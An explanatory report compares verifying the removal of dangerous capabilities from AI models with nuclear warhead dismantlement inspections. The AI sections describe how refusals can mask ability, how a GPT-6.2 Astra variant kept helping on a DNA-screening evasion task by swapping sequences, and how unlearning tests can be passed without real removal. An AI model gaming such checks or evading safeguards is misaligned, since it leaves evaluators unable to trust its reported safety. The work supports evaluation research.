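A model that succeeds at a task 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and about a 63% chance in a hundred. An evaluator who stopped after ten would probably report a score of zero. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional puzzles with 367 attempts at each. They think this many attempts may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker who needs to stay unnoticed on a live system.

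Besides filtering out hazardous documents, OpenAI had roughly halved several of the biology datasets used to pretrain gpt-oss. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced in this way, after training both to stop refusing. The two did about equally well on biology. This shows that a developer can prove it cut the data and still have a model that is just as capable. The result does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a dataset is a much milder step than removing a subject.

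The study estimates how dangerous gpt-oss could become compared with a model that OpenAI had already accepted. The result was reassuring by the standards of 2025, but it does not show that gpt-oss lacked knowledge of biology, so it does not support a claim of removal.

### Refusals and ability in GPT-6.2 Astra

When a developer keeps the weights private, outsiders depend on the developer for versions without safeguards. A recent example is SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), about a model OpenAI released on November 17, 2026. SecureBio received access on October 26, gave OpenAI its first findings on October 30, received updated versions on November 6, and delivered its final report on November 13.

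OpenAI supplied several variants of the model with different safeguards. One, which SecureBio calls "railfree", had neither outside filters nor trained refusals. It corresponds to the helpful-only versions that Anthropic tests. Another kept its trained refusals but had its biological filters off, and others had all the safeguards customers would encounter. The variants differed most clearly on a task that tests whether a model can get around DNA suppliers' screening of orders.

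| Variant | Missing safeguards | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Railfree | filters and trained refusals | 0% |
| Filters off, first version | filters | 2.1% |
| Filters off, updated version | filters | 100% |
| Production versions | none | 100% |

Earlier OpenAI models with their filters off had refused every request on this task, so the 2.1% was a surprise. In some cases the model replaced the dangerous genetic sequence with a harmless one and continued helping. SecureBio warned that a user could apply that help to the dangerous sequence. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied the updated version, which refused every request.

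This finding concerns refusals, so the jump from 2.1% to 100% is no evidence that the model had become less able to do the task. The finding still mattered because an attacker might get past the filters, or OpenAI might switch them off for trusted customers, leaving the trained refusals as the remaining protection.

The evidence about ability comes mainly from the railfree variant, which scored 69.8% on the same task, slightly below the 72.8% of GPT-6 Astra's railfree variant. On a test of practical virology, the first version with its filters off scored about 61%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio calculated its knowledge scores only from the questions the model answered, so that refusals would not count as mistakes. This correction works less well if a model refuses the most hazardous questions, because the score then measures its performance on the milder ones.

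The same gap had appeared a few months earlier. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a version with trained refusals that would not attempt the screening task, while the railfree variant did better on it than any model SecureBio had tested before.

A model's refusals can also change after release, even when the requests stay the same. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks models' responses to 542 biology requests, some hazardous and some harmless. In early November 2026, one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless requests to answering about 57%. A verifier who treated refusals as a sign of inability could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model a week apart.

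### Reporting results before and after safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should publish evaluation results from both before and after adding safeguards. The first set shows how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed, and the second shows how well they work. The researchers reviewed seven models and systems and found that most developers reported only one set.

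To illustrate the difference, they tested four models that were prominent at the time. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with the WMDP chemistry questions, which are mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests an attacker might make and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
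|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

The bottom three models look alike in the last column, but o1 had far more chemistry knowledge than Gemini 1.5 Pro. If someone stole the weights of all three and trained away the refusals, o1 would probably be the most useful to them. Bowen and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration of their framework rather than a formal safety evaluation.

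AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability with the relevant safeguards off, and says that the results do not reflect how the model performs in public use. Such a note prevents readers from confusing the two.

Unlearning and data filtering are safety measures, so claims of removal complicate the division into "before" and "after". A developer could describe an unlearned model as the version after mitigation and compare it with the original, even if much of the difference came from refusals. Separating the effects requires testing a version without the removal, a version with the removal but without refusals or filters, and the released product. Comparing the first two shows the effect of removal, and comparing the last two shows the effect of suppression. Moonshot's comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro was of the first kind.

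### Evidence from inside the model

All these tests measure only a model's outputs. Two papers from 2026 also examine its internal states, the numbers it computes while turning an input into an answer.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, tested several common unlearning methods on language models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal state whether the text it was processing belonged to the material it should have forgotten. The probes were often correct, even when the unlearning appeared to have worked by the usual output-based measures.

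To measure how much remained, they compared each model before and after unlearning. Let Y record whether a text belongs to the material to be forgotten, B the original model's internal state when it processes that text, and U the unlearned model's. I(Y; B) is the amount that B reveals about Y, and I(Y; U) is the amount that U reveals. Each divides into two parts:

I(Y; B) = (information only in B) + (information in both)

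I(Y; U) = (information only in U) + (information in both)

Goel and colleagues call the information only in B "unlearned knowledge", because the unlearned model no longer has it. They call the information in both models "residual knowledge", which complete unlearning would reduce to zero. They estimate residual knowledge by training one probe on each model and requiring the two probes to agree. Models with more residual knowledge were more vulnerable to known methods of reconstructing the forgotten data.

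The estimate is a lower bound, so a large value is firm evidence that the unlearning was incomplete, but a small one may only mean that the probes were too simple to find what was left. Li and colleagues' results illustrate the second possibility. Their probes barely did better than chance at extracting answers from the models unlearned with CUT, yet the method did not prevent relearning.

A model's outputs alone can mislead a verifier. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) found in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* that a provider could make a model's outputs pass the usual tests for unlearning about 97% of the time while leaving its internal representations unchanged.

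Their alternative compares the internal states of the original and changed models on the same examples. It measures which parts of the network respond, how far the internal state has moved, whether an example still resembles the same neighbors, and how well it still fits among examples of its kind. Any retraining shifts a network somewhat, so the method also measures similar examples the model was supposed to keep. It accepts the claim only if at least two of the measurements show a change in the forgotten examples too large to be due to chance. On average it was right about 95% to 99% of the time and caught more than 99% of the false claims.

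Both papers studied the removal of particular data rather than dangerous abilities. Goel and colleagues used news articles, material about Harry Potter and invented author profiles, and Zhou and colleagues used image classifiers. Both methods need a list of the forgotten examples, which nobody has for a hazardous capability. They also need the original model and a trustworthy way to read the internal states. Even then, Zhou and colleagues' method shows only that the developer changed how the network handles certain examples, not that the model can no longer do something harmful.

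Evidence from a model's internals is most useful for disproving a claim that a capability has been removed. If the knowledge seems to be gone from the model's outputs but a probe can still find it, the verifier has good reason to reject the claim. If neither the outputs nor the probe reveals it, the verifier should be more confident in the removal, but still has to consider how thorough the search was.

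### Levels of access

How thoroughly outside evaluators can search for a dangerous capability depends on the access the developer gives them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three aspects of access: what evaluators can do with the model, what they learn about it and how long they have. It combines these into three levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the level below it.

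| Level | What evaluators can do | What the developer tells them | Main value for a claim of absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the model before release, including versions without refusals or filters, and read its written reasoning | Topics left out of the training data, hazardous topics left in, and a summary of its own test results | Separates refusal from inability |
| AL2 | Train the model on their own data and see the probabilities it gives to possible outputs | How it ran its own tests and how it configures the model in use | Shows whether further training brings out the ability |
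| AL3 | Examine all the internal states and train the model toward goals of their own choosing | What the datasets contain, how it filtered them, and its full test reports | Allows a search for traces that outputs do not reveal |

AL1 is enough for WMDP questions and for most of what SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. It also includes versions saved at different points in training, which would help an evaluator check a claim of removal if one of them predated the removal. A study like the one OpenAI did of gpt-oss requires at least AL2. The probabilities available at that level also help evaluators detect rare successes. If a model gives the correct short answer a 1% probability, an evaluator can see that directly instead of asking the question hundreds of times. A full examination of internal states requires AL3.

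Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice are expected to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not define the term in detail. Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 the minimum under the code and AL2 clearly feasible for developers.

The code treats 20 working days as enough for most evaluations, but evaluators often get less. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside groups, including AISI, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio had from April 2 to April 9, 2026, for one assessment, and its work on GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 working days from first access to final report. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A short deadline weakens both of the first two premises, because evaluators have to rely on existing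 tasks and can spend less effort on getting the model to perform at its best.

More of one kind of access does not fully make up for a lack of another. An evaluator who knows exactly what was in the training data may still miss a hidden behavior that only examining the model's internal states would reveal. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried full internal access on any model with private weights. The evidence that such access uncovers more came from models with public weights.

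## How warhead dismantlement has been verified

Governments have studied the trade-off between access and secrecy in warhead dismantlement since the 1960s, mostly through research and rehearsal. No treaty has yet required inspected dismantlement, because past arms control agreements did not cover the warheads themselves (Podvig, 2023, *Menzingen Verification Experiment*).

New START, the last major nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, came closest to verifying warhead dismantlement. It limited the number of warheads on deployed missiles and let inspectors check that number, but either side could take warheads off its missiles and keep them in storage. In 2024, the United States eliminated six Minuteman III missiles and the first stages of eight Trident II missiles under the treaty, according to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025).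 The treaty expired in February 2026, and a US official quoted by RFE/RL denied that any informal understanding was keeping it in effect.

### One bomb from declaration to storage

*Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) describes how the United States takes a weapon apart. The armed forces remove a retired weapon from its missile or aircraft and store it until the Department of Energy collects it. At the department's Pantex plant in Texas, workers separate the high explosives from the nuclear components, which takes between five days and three weeks. They burn the explosives and store the plutonium components. An inspector would have to follow the weapon through all of these steps.

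The United Kingdom and Norway rehearsed such an inspection in June 2009, after a preparatory visit in December 2008. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played Torland, a nuclear-armed country with ten "Odin" bombs left. The British played inspectors from Luvania, a country without nuclear weapons that Torland had invited to verify the dismantlement of one bomb. According to the two countries' paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), no nuclear-armed state had previously worked with a non-nuclear one on this kind of research.

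The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. Using a mock bomb and swapping roles kept real secrets out of the exercise. This mattered because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons. The UK takes this to mean that an inspection must not reveal any design information to the inspector (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012, *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement*).

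The process began with Torland's declaration, which limited every later step because inspectors can only confirm what the host has declared. For example, if the host doesn't state how much plutonium a weapon contains, inspectors have no amount to check against.

Whenever the bomb was in transit or in storage, the inspectors had to be sure that nobody had opened or swapped its container. An unbroken record of such evidence is called a chain of custody. A tag identifies a container, and a seal shows whether someone has opened it. Torland supplied the seals, so the inspectors needed a way to recognize the ones they had approved. They glued glitter to each seal in a random pattern and photographed it. Later they took a second photograph and switched rapidly between the two images, which makes any difference easy to spot.

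Before Torland's staff took the bomb apart, the inspectors had to confirm that the room held no other nuclear material that could later be mistaken for the bomb's. They searched it with radiation detectors and applied seals inside. The plan also included cameras pointed at places Torland did not consider sensitive, such as ceilings and unused exits. Torland's staff then worked in private while the inspectors monitored every person, tool and container that entered or left, except the sealed containers declared to hold the weapon or its parts.

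After each stage, the inspectors had to establish where the nuclear component was. They checked the container that was supposed to hold it with an instrument that showed only a green or red light, and used ordinary detectors to confirm that the other containers held nothing radioactive. When the work was finished, they searched the room again for anything left behind. The nuclear component then went to a monitored store in a sealed container, and the two sides counted the bomb as dismantled.

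Torland protected its secrets through managed access, which lets people without security clearance into sensitive places under agreed rules. The inspectors gave up their phones and watches and went through a metal detector search. Escorts stayed with them, and shrouds covered sensitive objects. Torland supplied the equipment used in the secure area, and its staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. Torland also reviewed the inspectors' notes before releasing them.

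Several of these protections weakened the evidence. A shroud that hides a sensitive tool could also hide nuclear material, and the inspectors could not seal a tool that the host needed for the work. They had to rely on the host's equipment, which they did not authenticate during the exercise. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found it almost impossible to seal the vehicles to their satisfaction. The host's controls also had gaps, because inspectors sometimes outnumbered the host's staff and could have taken measurements unsupervised.

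Both teams nevertheless finished highly confident that they had met their obligations. That was their own judgment, and Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure such confidence.

### Whether the bomb was real

The inspectors were confident that the object declared as an Odin bomb had gone through the declared process, but they could not confirm that it was an Odin bomb. The instrument showed only that it contained the expected kind of radioactive material, and the host's documents about its history supported the declaration but did not prove it. Even a perfect chain of custody would not rule out that the object was a decoy from the start. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the "initialization problem" and say that it remains unsolved.

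A US Department of Energy study group in 1996–97 also found it very difficult to determine whether an object arriving for dismantlement was a genuine warhead, according to Cliff and colleagues. The group suggested starting the chain of custody earlier, at a military storage depot or the site where the weapon was deployed. An object that the armed forces have kept on a working missile is less likely to be a fake. The group also suggested comparing the radiation from the complete warhead with that from its separated components.

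Another option is to let inspectors measure the warhead openly. That happened in July 1989 aboard the *Slava*, a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. The United States was arguing that nobody could adequately verify limits on nuclear cruise missiles carried by ships. To show otherwise, the Soviet Union invited five American scientists to examine a missile with a nuclear warhead. The scientists came through the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private organization, and the US government discouraged them from going.

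The Americans placed a detector about 70 centimeters from the center of the warhead and left it running for around 20 minutes. They recorded the full spectrum of gamma rays, which can identify the materials present, and did not filter the results. The spectrum showed both uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Cliff and colleagues report that most analysts think this single measurement revealed no sensitive design information. Thomas Cochran, who led the American team, said that the scientists took only one reading because a series at different distances might have revealed such information.

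Soviet scientists also tried to detect the warhead from farther away. A helicopter flying past at distances of 30 and 80 meters detected neutrons and located their source on the ship, but could not identify the type of weapon. A gamma-ray detector on a nearby vessel gave unsatisfactory results.

Even the close measurement left some doubt, since Anderson and colleagues mention suggestions that the material was not a warhead. An open measurement can show which materials are present, but inspectors without a trusted reference for that type of weapon still have to decide whether those materials make up a warhead. The two governments did not run a follow-up experiment. They left these missiles out of the START treaty they were negotiating, so they no longer needed a way to verify them.

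### What Field Test 34 measured

The US Department of Defense and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency ran Field Test 34 for four months in 1967. They counted how often inspectors were right, whereas the British and Norwegian teams reported how confident they felt. Cliff and colleagues describe the test from its declassified final report.

The organizers presented 72 objects for destruction at four American nuclear plants. Forty were real weapons due for retirement and 32 were fakes. Twenty-six Americans, nearly all serving military officers with some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry, played Soviet inspectors. They worked in teams of two or four, with different levels of access, and had to say whether each object was a real weapon. The organizers also counted the pieces of classified information exposed at each level, in the plants as well as on the weapons.

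| Access level | What inspectors could do with each weapon | Correct judgments | Classified items exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examine, measure and weigh the outside | 48% | 34 |
| 2 | Also look through open access doors and use Geiger counters | 68% | 41 |
| 3 | Also take photographs and identify types of radiation | 75% | 60 |
| 4 | Also examine X-ray images | 80% | 112 |

At the lowest level, the inspectors were mostly guessing. They would have been right more often, 56% of the time, if they had called every object real. The second level raised the share of correct judgments by 20 percentage points and exposed only seven more classified items. Going from the third level to the fourth added five percentage points and exposed 52 more items, all during the inspection of the weapons themselves.

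Those last five points may have been due to chance, since two-person teams improved from 61% to 83% between the third and fourth levels while four-person teams fell from 89% to 78%. The evidence for a large gain at the second level is firmer because both sizes of team improved. A host and an inspector choosing rules from these results would have good reason to allow the second level and to debate whether to allow the X-rays.

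The disclosure figures probably overstate what a careful host would reveal, because the organizers did not try to hide classified features. The inspectors noticed only 56% of the classified information and other data exposed to them, but they noticed more with practice, so a host could not count on experienced inspectors missing as much.

The organizers also tested whether inspectors could detect false results when plants analyzed the recovered uranium and plutonium. The inspectors caught seven of 187 attempts at deception, or about 4%, mostly because of faulty equipment or mistakes by laboratory staff. A team of three professional scientists from one of the plants caught none of the 12 attempts made against it. Expertise did not help much because the host controlled the laboratory. The organizers concluded that inspectors needed complete control of the equipment, preferably in their own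 laboratories. Outside evaluators are in a comparable position when they test an AI model on the developer's computers.

The final report recommended deciding how to balance openness and secrecy before any real inspection. A purpose-built plant with tight limits on access might protect almost all the classified information, but the inspectors' confidence would be "very low". They would need complete access to the destruction process to be reasonably certain that the weapons were genuine.

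### Inspections that a host might accept

The Department of Energy study group compared four ways to monitor dismantlement at existing American plants. It rated each option twice, first for inspections that kept warhead design information secret and then for inspections under an agreement to share some of it. The table lists each pair of ratings in that order.

| Option | Confidence in dismantlement | Risk of accidental disclosure | Cost to prepare |
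|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor storage areas and follow weapons to the entrance of the dismantlement area | Low; moderate | Low; low to moderate | $2.5 million |
| 2. Add checks on everything entering or leaving a separate part of that area | Moderate; high | Low to moderate; moderate | $12 million |
| 3. Add to option 1 the tracking of weapons to and from the disassembly rooms | Moderate; moderate to high | Moderate; moderate to high | $6.5 million |
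| 4. Add to option 3 observation of the disassembly itself | Moderate; high | High; high | $6.5 million |

If the host kept its design information secret, the group rated watching the disassembly as giving no more confidence than guarding the boundary, with a higher risk of disclosure. Inspectors would have to watch through masks or with a restricted view, which could hide the details they most wanted to check. Guarding the boundary required inspectors to be there permanently, at $5.5 million a year, and the group thought Russia was unlikely to agree to that. These ratings were the judgments of experts from the department and its laboratories, unlike the Field Test 34 figures, which came from an experiment.

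The group also recommended considering a plant designed for inspection from the start. A single weapon was hard to follow at Pantex because the disassembly rooms were scattered across the site, there was little space for observers, and several weapons were in different stages of dismantlement at once.

In December 2010, the UK and Norway ran an exercise to test how much an inspection depends on the host's attitude. This time the British played the host country, Torland, at a site belonging to the UK's Atomic Weapons Establishment, and Norwegians played the inspectors. The planners told the hosts to put security first and to react to requests rather than offer help, according to the UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors*.

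Torland refused to provide maps of the site or information about the bomb's container and transport. Only four inspectors could enter the storage building at a time, for no more than 75 minutes. The two sides had not agreed on what counted as the "facility", so the inspectors lost much of that time changing into protective clothing. They could not explore the building well enough to identify routes someone could use to remove nuclear material.

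The two sides partly solved the problem of trusting the host's equipment. The inspectors picked two sets of seals at random from Torland's supply, took one away for destructive testing, and left the other for use on the container. Random selection makes it risky for the host to tamper with any of the seals, because the host does not know which ones the inspectors will take. But both sides lost sight of the second set for part of the time before Torland's staff applied it, which broke the chain of custody for the seals.

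The inspectors completed their tasks, but they were much less confident in the results than in the earlier exercises. The host's attitude was different, but so were the site and the people, and this was a first visit rather than a full inspection. Still, the exercise showed that a host can follow the agreed rules and leave inspectors with little useful evidence.

### Converted bombers and launch tubes under New START

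Under New START, the United States converted some bombers and submarines so that they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons, and asked Russia to accept that the ability was gone. Removing a capability from an AI model is more like these conversions than like destroying a warhead, because the converted bombers and submarines stayed in service.

New START limited each side to 800 missile launchers and nuclear bombers, whether deployed or not. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, this limit was meant to prevent either side from keeping a large reserve that it could quickly deploy. A converted launcher or bomber no longer counted toward the total. The War Zone's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt* reports that the United States converted 41 B-52H bombers and sealed four missile tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class ballistic missile submarines.

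In February 2018, Russia announced that it could not confirm that these conversions had worked. *New START controversies* (Podvig, 2018) describes the dispute. The treaty allowed each side to convert a launcher or bomber by making it "incapable" of using the banned weapons, in a way that let the other side "confirm the results". As Podvig understood it, the US Navy had removed part of the launching mechanism from each tube and bolted the cover shut. Russia objected that the Navy could reverse this. The United States replied that the treaty did not require an irreversible change and that Russia could keep inspecting the tubes for as long as the treaty was in force.

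Podvig at first thought Russia probably had a point, because a tube that could still be used for a missile after some repair work looked more like an empty launcher than a former one. He softened that view after a reader pointed him to a list of permitted procedures in the treaty's protocol. One procedure made the tube too small for a missile, which would have been hard to undo, but a country could choose any procedure on the list. If the results were ambiguous, the converting country had to give a demonstration, but the treaty did not require the other country to find it convincing.

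In AI terms, the treaty required the capability to be removed but didn't specify how hard it had to be to restore, so both governments could cite the treaty's wording. They considered a joint statement setting out their disagreement but did not issue one. In a letter reported in *Russia Claims US Violating Treaty Over 'Unverified' B-52 Bombers, Missiles* (2019), Russia pressed for the issue to be resolved before further talks.

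The American answer depended on inspections continuing, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023, which Podvig describes as the end of the treaty's verification in practice. When the treaty was about to expire, Scappatura and Tanter (2026), in *After New START*, counted 30 converted B-52s in the active fleet. After it expired, the US Air Force said it was prepared to restore nuclear capability to all its B-52s if ordered, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable*. This bears out the worry about relying on reversible changes, because the restriction lasted only as long as the agreement. It does not prove that the United States broke the treaty, which permitted such changes.

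### The Menzingen experiment

Inspectors in the Menzingen experiment had to show that a site contained no nuclear weapons. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research and its partners held the exercise on March 8, 2023, at a former air defense base in Switzerland. In the scenario, countries had agreed to move nuclear weapons away from the bases where forces would prepare them for use, and inspectors visited a declared storage site to check that the weapons were gone. Because the site should have held no weapons, the host had no warhead design to protect there, though it could still have had other secrets.

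The inspectors first compared the base with a diagram the host had supplied and found several structures that were not on it, including a bunker that looked like those used for storage. Following the script, the host refused to let them in. The inspectors photographed the entrance, measured the door and recorded a formal challenge.

The inspectors also examined containers in two bunkers. Depending on the type of container, they could either look inside or had to rely on radiation measurements. *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe* (Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues, 2023) describes the neutron and gamma-ray measurements. To test these measurements, the organizers prepared four more bunkers, two for neutrons and two for gamma rays. In each pair, one container held a radioactive source and the other was empty, and the inspectors did not know which was which.

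A neutron detector registers some neutrons even when no weapon is nearby, so the inspectors first measured this natural background. If B is the number of counts expected from the background during the measurement, they would report an anomaly if the count exceeded

R = B + 4√B

Random variation in a background count B is usually about √B, so if B is correct, the count from an empty container should almost never exceed the limit R. The inspectors measured a background of 13 counts in 150 seconds, which gave a limit of 28 after rounding up. The container with the neutron source produced 4,485 counts and the empty one produced 45. Both exceeded the limit, so the inspectors had to report an anomaly for the empty container too.

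The likely cause was the source in the neighboring bunker. After the organizers removed all the sources, the detector recorded only 1.5 counts in the bunker that had seemed suspicious. The inspectors had measured the background outdoors because they could not move the container out of the bunker. If they could have measured the empty bunker with the source still next door, the background figure would have included the stray neutrons. A background figure that was too high would be more dangerous, because it could let a real weapon pass, and the host controls the site.

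The gamma-ray method correctly distinguished its two containers, but it nearly gave another false alarm. In the energy range used to look for plutonium, the detector recorded 130 counts above background for the empty container, and 146 would have been classed as an anomaly. The inspectors had turned the detector toward a different part of the bunker to measure the background, which may explain the excess.

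For the inspection report, the organizers treated the empty container with the neutron anomaly as one of those found in the inspected bunkers. The inspectors therefore concluded that they could not confirm the absence of nuclear weapons, although there were none on the base. Their simpler checks had suggested that there was no weapon inside. One inspector partly lifted the corresponding container and its pallet, which suggested that it weighed less than 100 kilograms, and it sounded like empty plastic when tapped. The agreed procedure did not include these checks, so the inspectors could not base their formal conclusion on them.

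Podvig thinks the most important lesson is the need for a good baseline, not only for the radiation but also for the diagram and satellite images of the site. Tests of filtered AI models also need a baseline, and an unfiltered counterpart can provide one.

He also concludes that inspectors should be able to choose any building on the site, not only those the host has labeled as possible weapon stores. This is feasible when the search covers a few known bases. Inspectors would need the right to visit almost any facility in a country to show that the whole country had no nuclear weapons.

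## Information barriers in warhead inspection

At Menzingen, the inspectors could see their detector's exact neutron count because the host had no warhead there to protect. A host presenting a real weapon would not allow that, but it might agree to an information barrier, a device or procedure that takes a sensitive measurement and reveals only an agreed type of result, such as yes or no. For warheads, the barrier is usually a box of electronics between a radiation detector and two lights, one green and one red.

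All nuclear weapons contain radioactive material that gives off gamma rays. The number of gamma rays at each energy, called a spectrum, depends on the object's mass, shape and isotopes (forms of an element that differ in atomic weight). Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, warn that such measurements would generally reveal design information and could help someone reverse engineer the weapon. The American scientists aboard the *Slava* in 1989 took only one reading for a similar reason.

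### From the detector to the light

Kütt and Glaser built an experimental barrier, IBX II, around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. It works in six steps:

1. A gamma ray hits a crystal of sodium iodide, which gives off a flash of light. A sensor turns the flash into an electrical pulse, and a stronger gamma ray produces a higher pulse.
2. A circuit measures the height of the pulse and assigns it to one of 256 channels.
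3. The computer adds one to the count for that channel. It stops after 262,144 pulses, which should take two to three minutes at one meter from a warhead.
4. The computer corrects the energy scale, using gamma rays of a known energy from pieces of welding rod placed around the crystal.
5. It merges the channels into 12 broad energy bands and compares the counts with a stored reference.
6. It displays the result. The prototype uses a monitor, but a version for real inspections would probably have a few lights.

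The machine holds the spectrum from the third step onward, but the inspector receives only the result of the last step. This protects the host, but it also prevents the inspector from learning why an item failed. At Menzingen, the empty container that gave a false alarm had a far lower neutron count than the one with the radioactive source, but an information barrier would have shown the same red light for both.

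### Attributes and templates

The two sides also have to agree on when the instrument should show a green light. With the attribute method, the instrument checks whether an object has certain general properties, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. With the template method, it compares the object's measurements with those of a reference item that both sides accept as genuine.

Attributes are easier to agree on because the inspector does not need a genuine warhead for comparison and nobody has to store a secret record. The host also knows in advance what will pass, so it can be confident that its real warheads will not fail unexpectedly. But a dishonest host can use the same knowledge to cheat, because plutonium that meets the agreed criteria will pass even if it was never part of a weapon.

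A template is harder to satisfy with a decoy, because the object has to match a whole pattern. Template measurements can also use simpler detectors and take minutes, whereas attribute measurements can take several hours. IBX II measures the match with a standard statistical formula:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the number of counts from the inspected object in energy band i, Tᵢ is the number in the template, and Σ means adding the results for all 12 bands. Suppose one band of the template has 10,000 counts. An object with 10,100 counts in that band adds 1 to the total, which could easily be due to chance. An object with 10,500 adds 25, which probably reflects a real difference.

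The two sides still have to negotiate how large χ² may be, since genuine warheads of one type differ in age and in small details of manufacture. With a higher limit, the test would reject fewer real weapons but let more decoys through.

The template method also needs a reference item known to be genuine, the same initialization problem that arose in the British and Norwegian exercises. Kütt and Glaser suggest taking a warhead at random from its missile or aircraft while inspectors watch. A host could defeat this only if it had already put fake warheads on some of its working weapons.

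Even if the reference item is genuine, the template contains the secrets the barrier is meant to protect. The template must be kept between inspections without the inspector reading it or the host changing it. Glaser and co-authors propose recording it on punched cards. Public masks placed over the cards could reveal selected features, such as total counts in certain energy bands, while hiding the rest.

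### The Trilateral Initiative

The most developed plan for using information barriers came from the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material around the world, designed a system for monitoring material from dismantled weapons. Thomas Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the two countries would submit plutonium whose shape and composition were still secret, and could not later take it back for weapons.

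The parties considered asking inspectors to confirm that the objects were warheads or warhead parts. They decided against it, partly because the IAEA would have needed templates that it could trust. Inspectors would instead accept secret objects without establishing what they were, provided that each had three attributes:

1. It contained plutonium.
2. It had at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, which was true of the plutonium in both countries' weapons.
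3. The mass of plutonium was above an agreed minimum, which could differ from one facility to another.

The working group first looked for a measurement that could not pick up secrets, which would have made a barrier unnecessary, but found none that was suitable. It settled on gamma-ray measurements for the first two attributes and a combination of gamma-ray and neutron measurements for the mass, all behind a barrier. One American prototype, which checked six attributes, used four computers to collect the data and a fifth to combine them.

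The information barrier was needed only until the plutonium had been converted to a form with no secret properties. Sealed containers would go to a conversion plant, and inspectors would monitor everything that crossed the plant's boundary. The IAEA could then use its normal methods on the converted plutonium. To decide how many containers to check, the working group assumed that the strategic balance might change if a country took back about 1% of the monitored material.

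By November 2001, Russia and the United States were close to agreeing on a model contract with the IAEA. Shea attributes the end of the project to politics. The new Bush administration did not support the disarmament program that included the project, President Putin's government was less interested than its predecessor, and a separate agreement on plutonium had already drawn attention away. In 2002 the parties declared the initiative a success and left each country to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA. According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), an account of a seminar in Vienna, those negotiations never took place.

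In its final report, the working group said it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the verification. That seems too optimistic, because Shea told the seminar about one unresolved problem. Nobody had worked out how one party could satisfy itself that an instrument was trustworthy without making the other parties trust it less.

### Why each side distrusts the instrument

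The host and the inspector must both trust the same instrument at the same time. The host needs assurance, called certification, that the instrument won't leak secrets through a hidden transmitter or a malfunction. The inspector needs to know that it measures accurately and has no hidden switch the host could use to fake a passing result, which is called authentication.

The difficulty is that time alone with the machine makes one side trust it more and the other trust it less. If the inspector supplies the machine, the host will want to examine it before it goes near a warhead and keep it afterward, in case some of the measurement is still in its memory. In *Vintage Verification*, a 2017 talk, Kütt and Glaser list both demands among the reasons warhead inspections are so hard. Under these demands, the host is the last to hold the machine before the measurement, and the inspector never gets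 it back.

Kütt and Glaser quote a Russian weapons expert who watched a demonstration at an American laboratory in the early 2000s: "All I see is a green LED with a battery connected to it." He meant that a working instrument and a fake one would have looked the same to him, not that the Americans were cheating. Glaser makes the same point in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019). A host that builds the machine and controls the place where it is used can make it show green whenever it likes.

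American and Russian weapons laboratories both tried to build a processor that the two sides could trust. *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007) reports that a Russian institute evaluated one from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States and then began developing its own. According to *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021), developers have not settled on a common design. Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that, after thirty years of research, nobody had demonstrated an information barrier that a host would allow near secret items and an inspector would trust.

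### The UK-Norway instrument

The United Kingdom and Norway tried designing the instrument together. If both sides choose every part and specify exactly what the instrument should do, neither has to accept a finished machine from the other. Hoibraten (2011) describes two early prototypes, one built in each country to the same plans. Both detected the radioactive cobalt that stood in for plutonium in the 2009 exercise.

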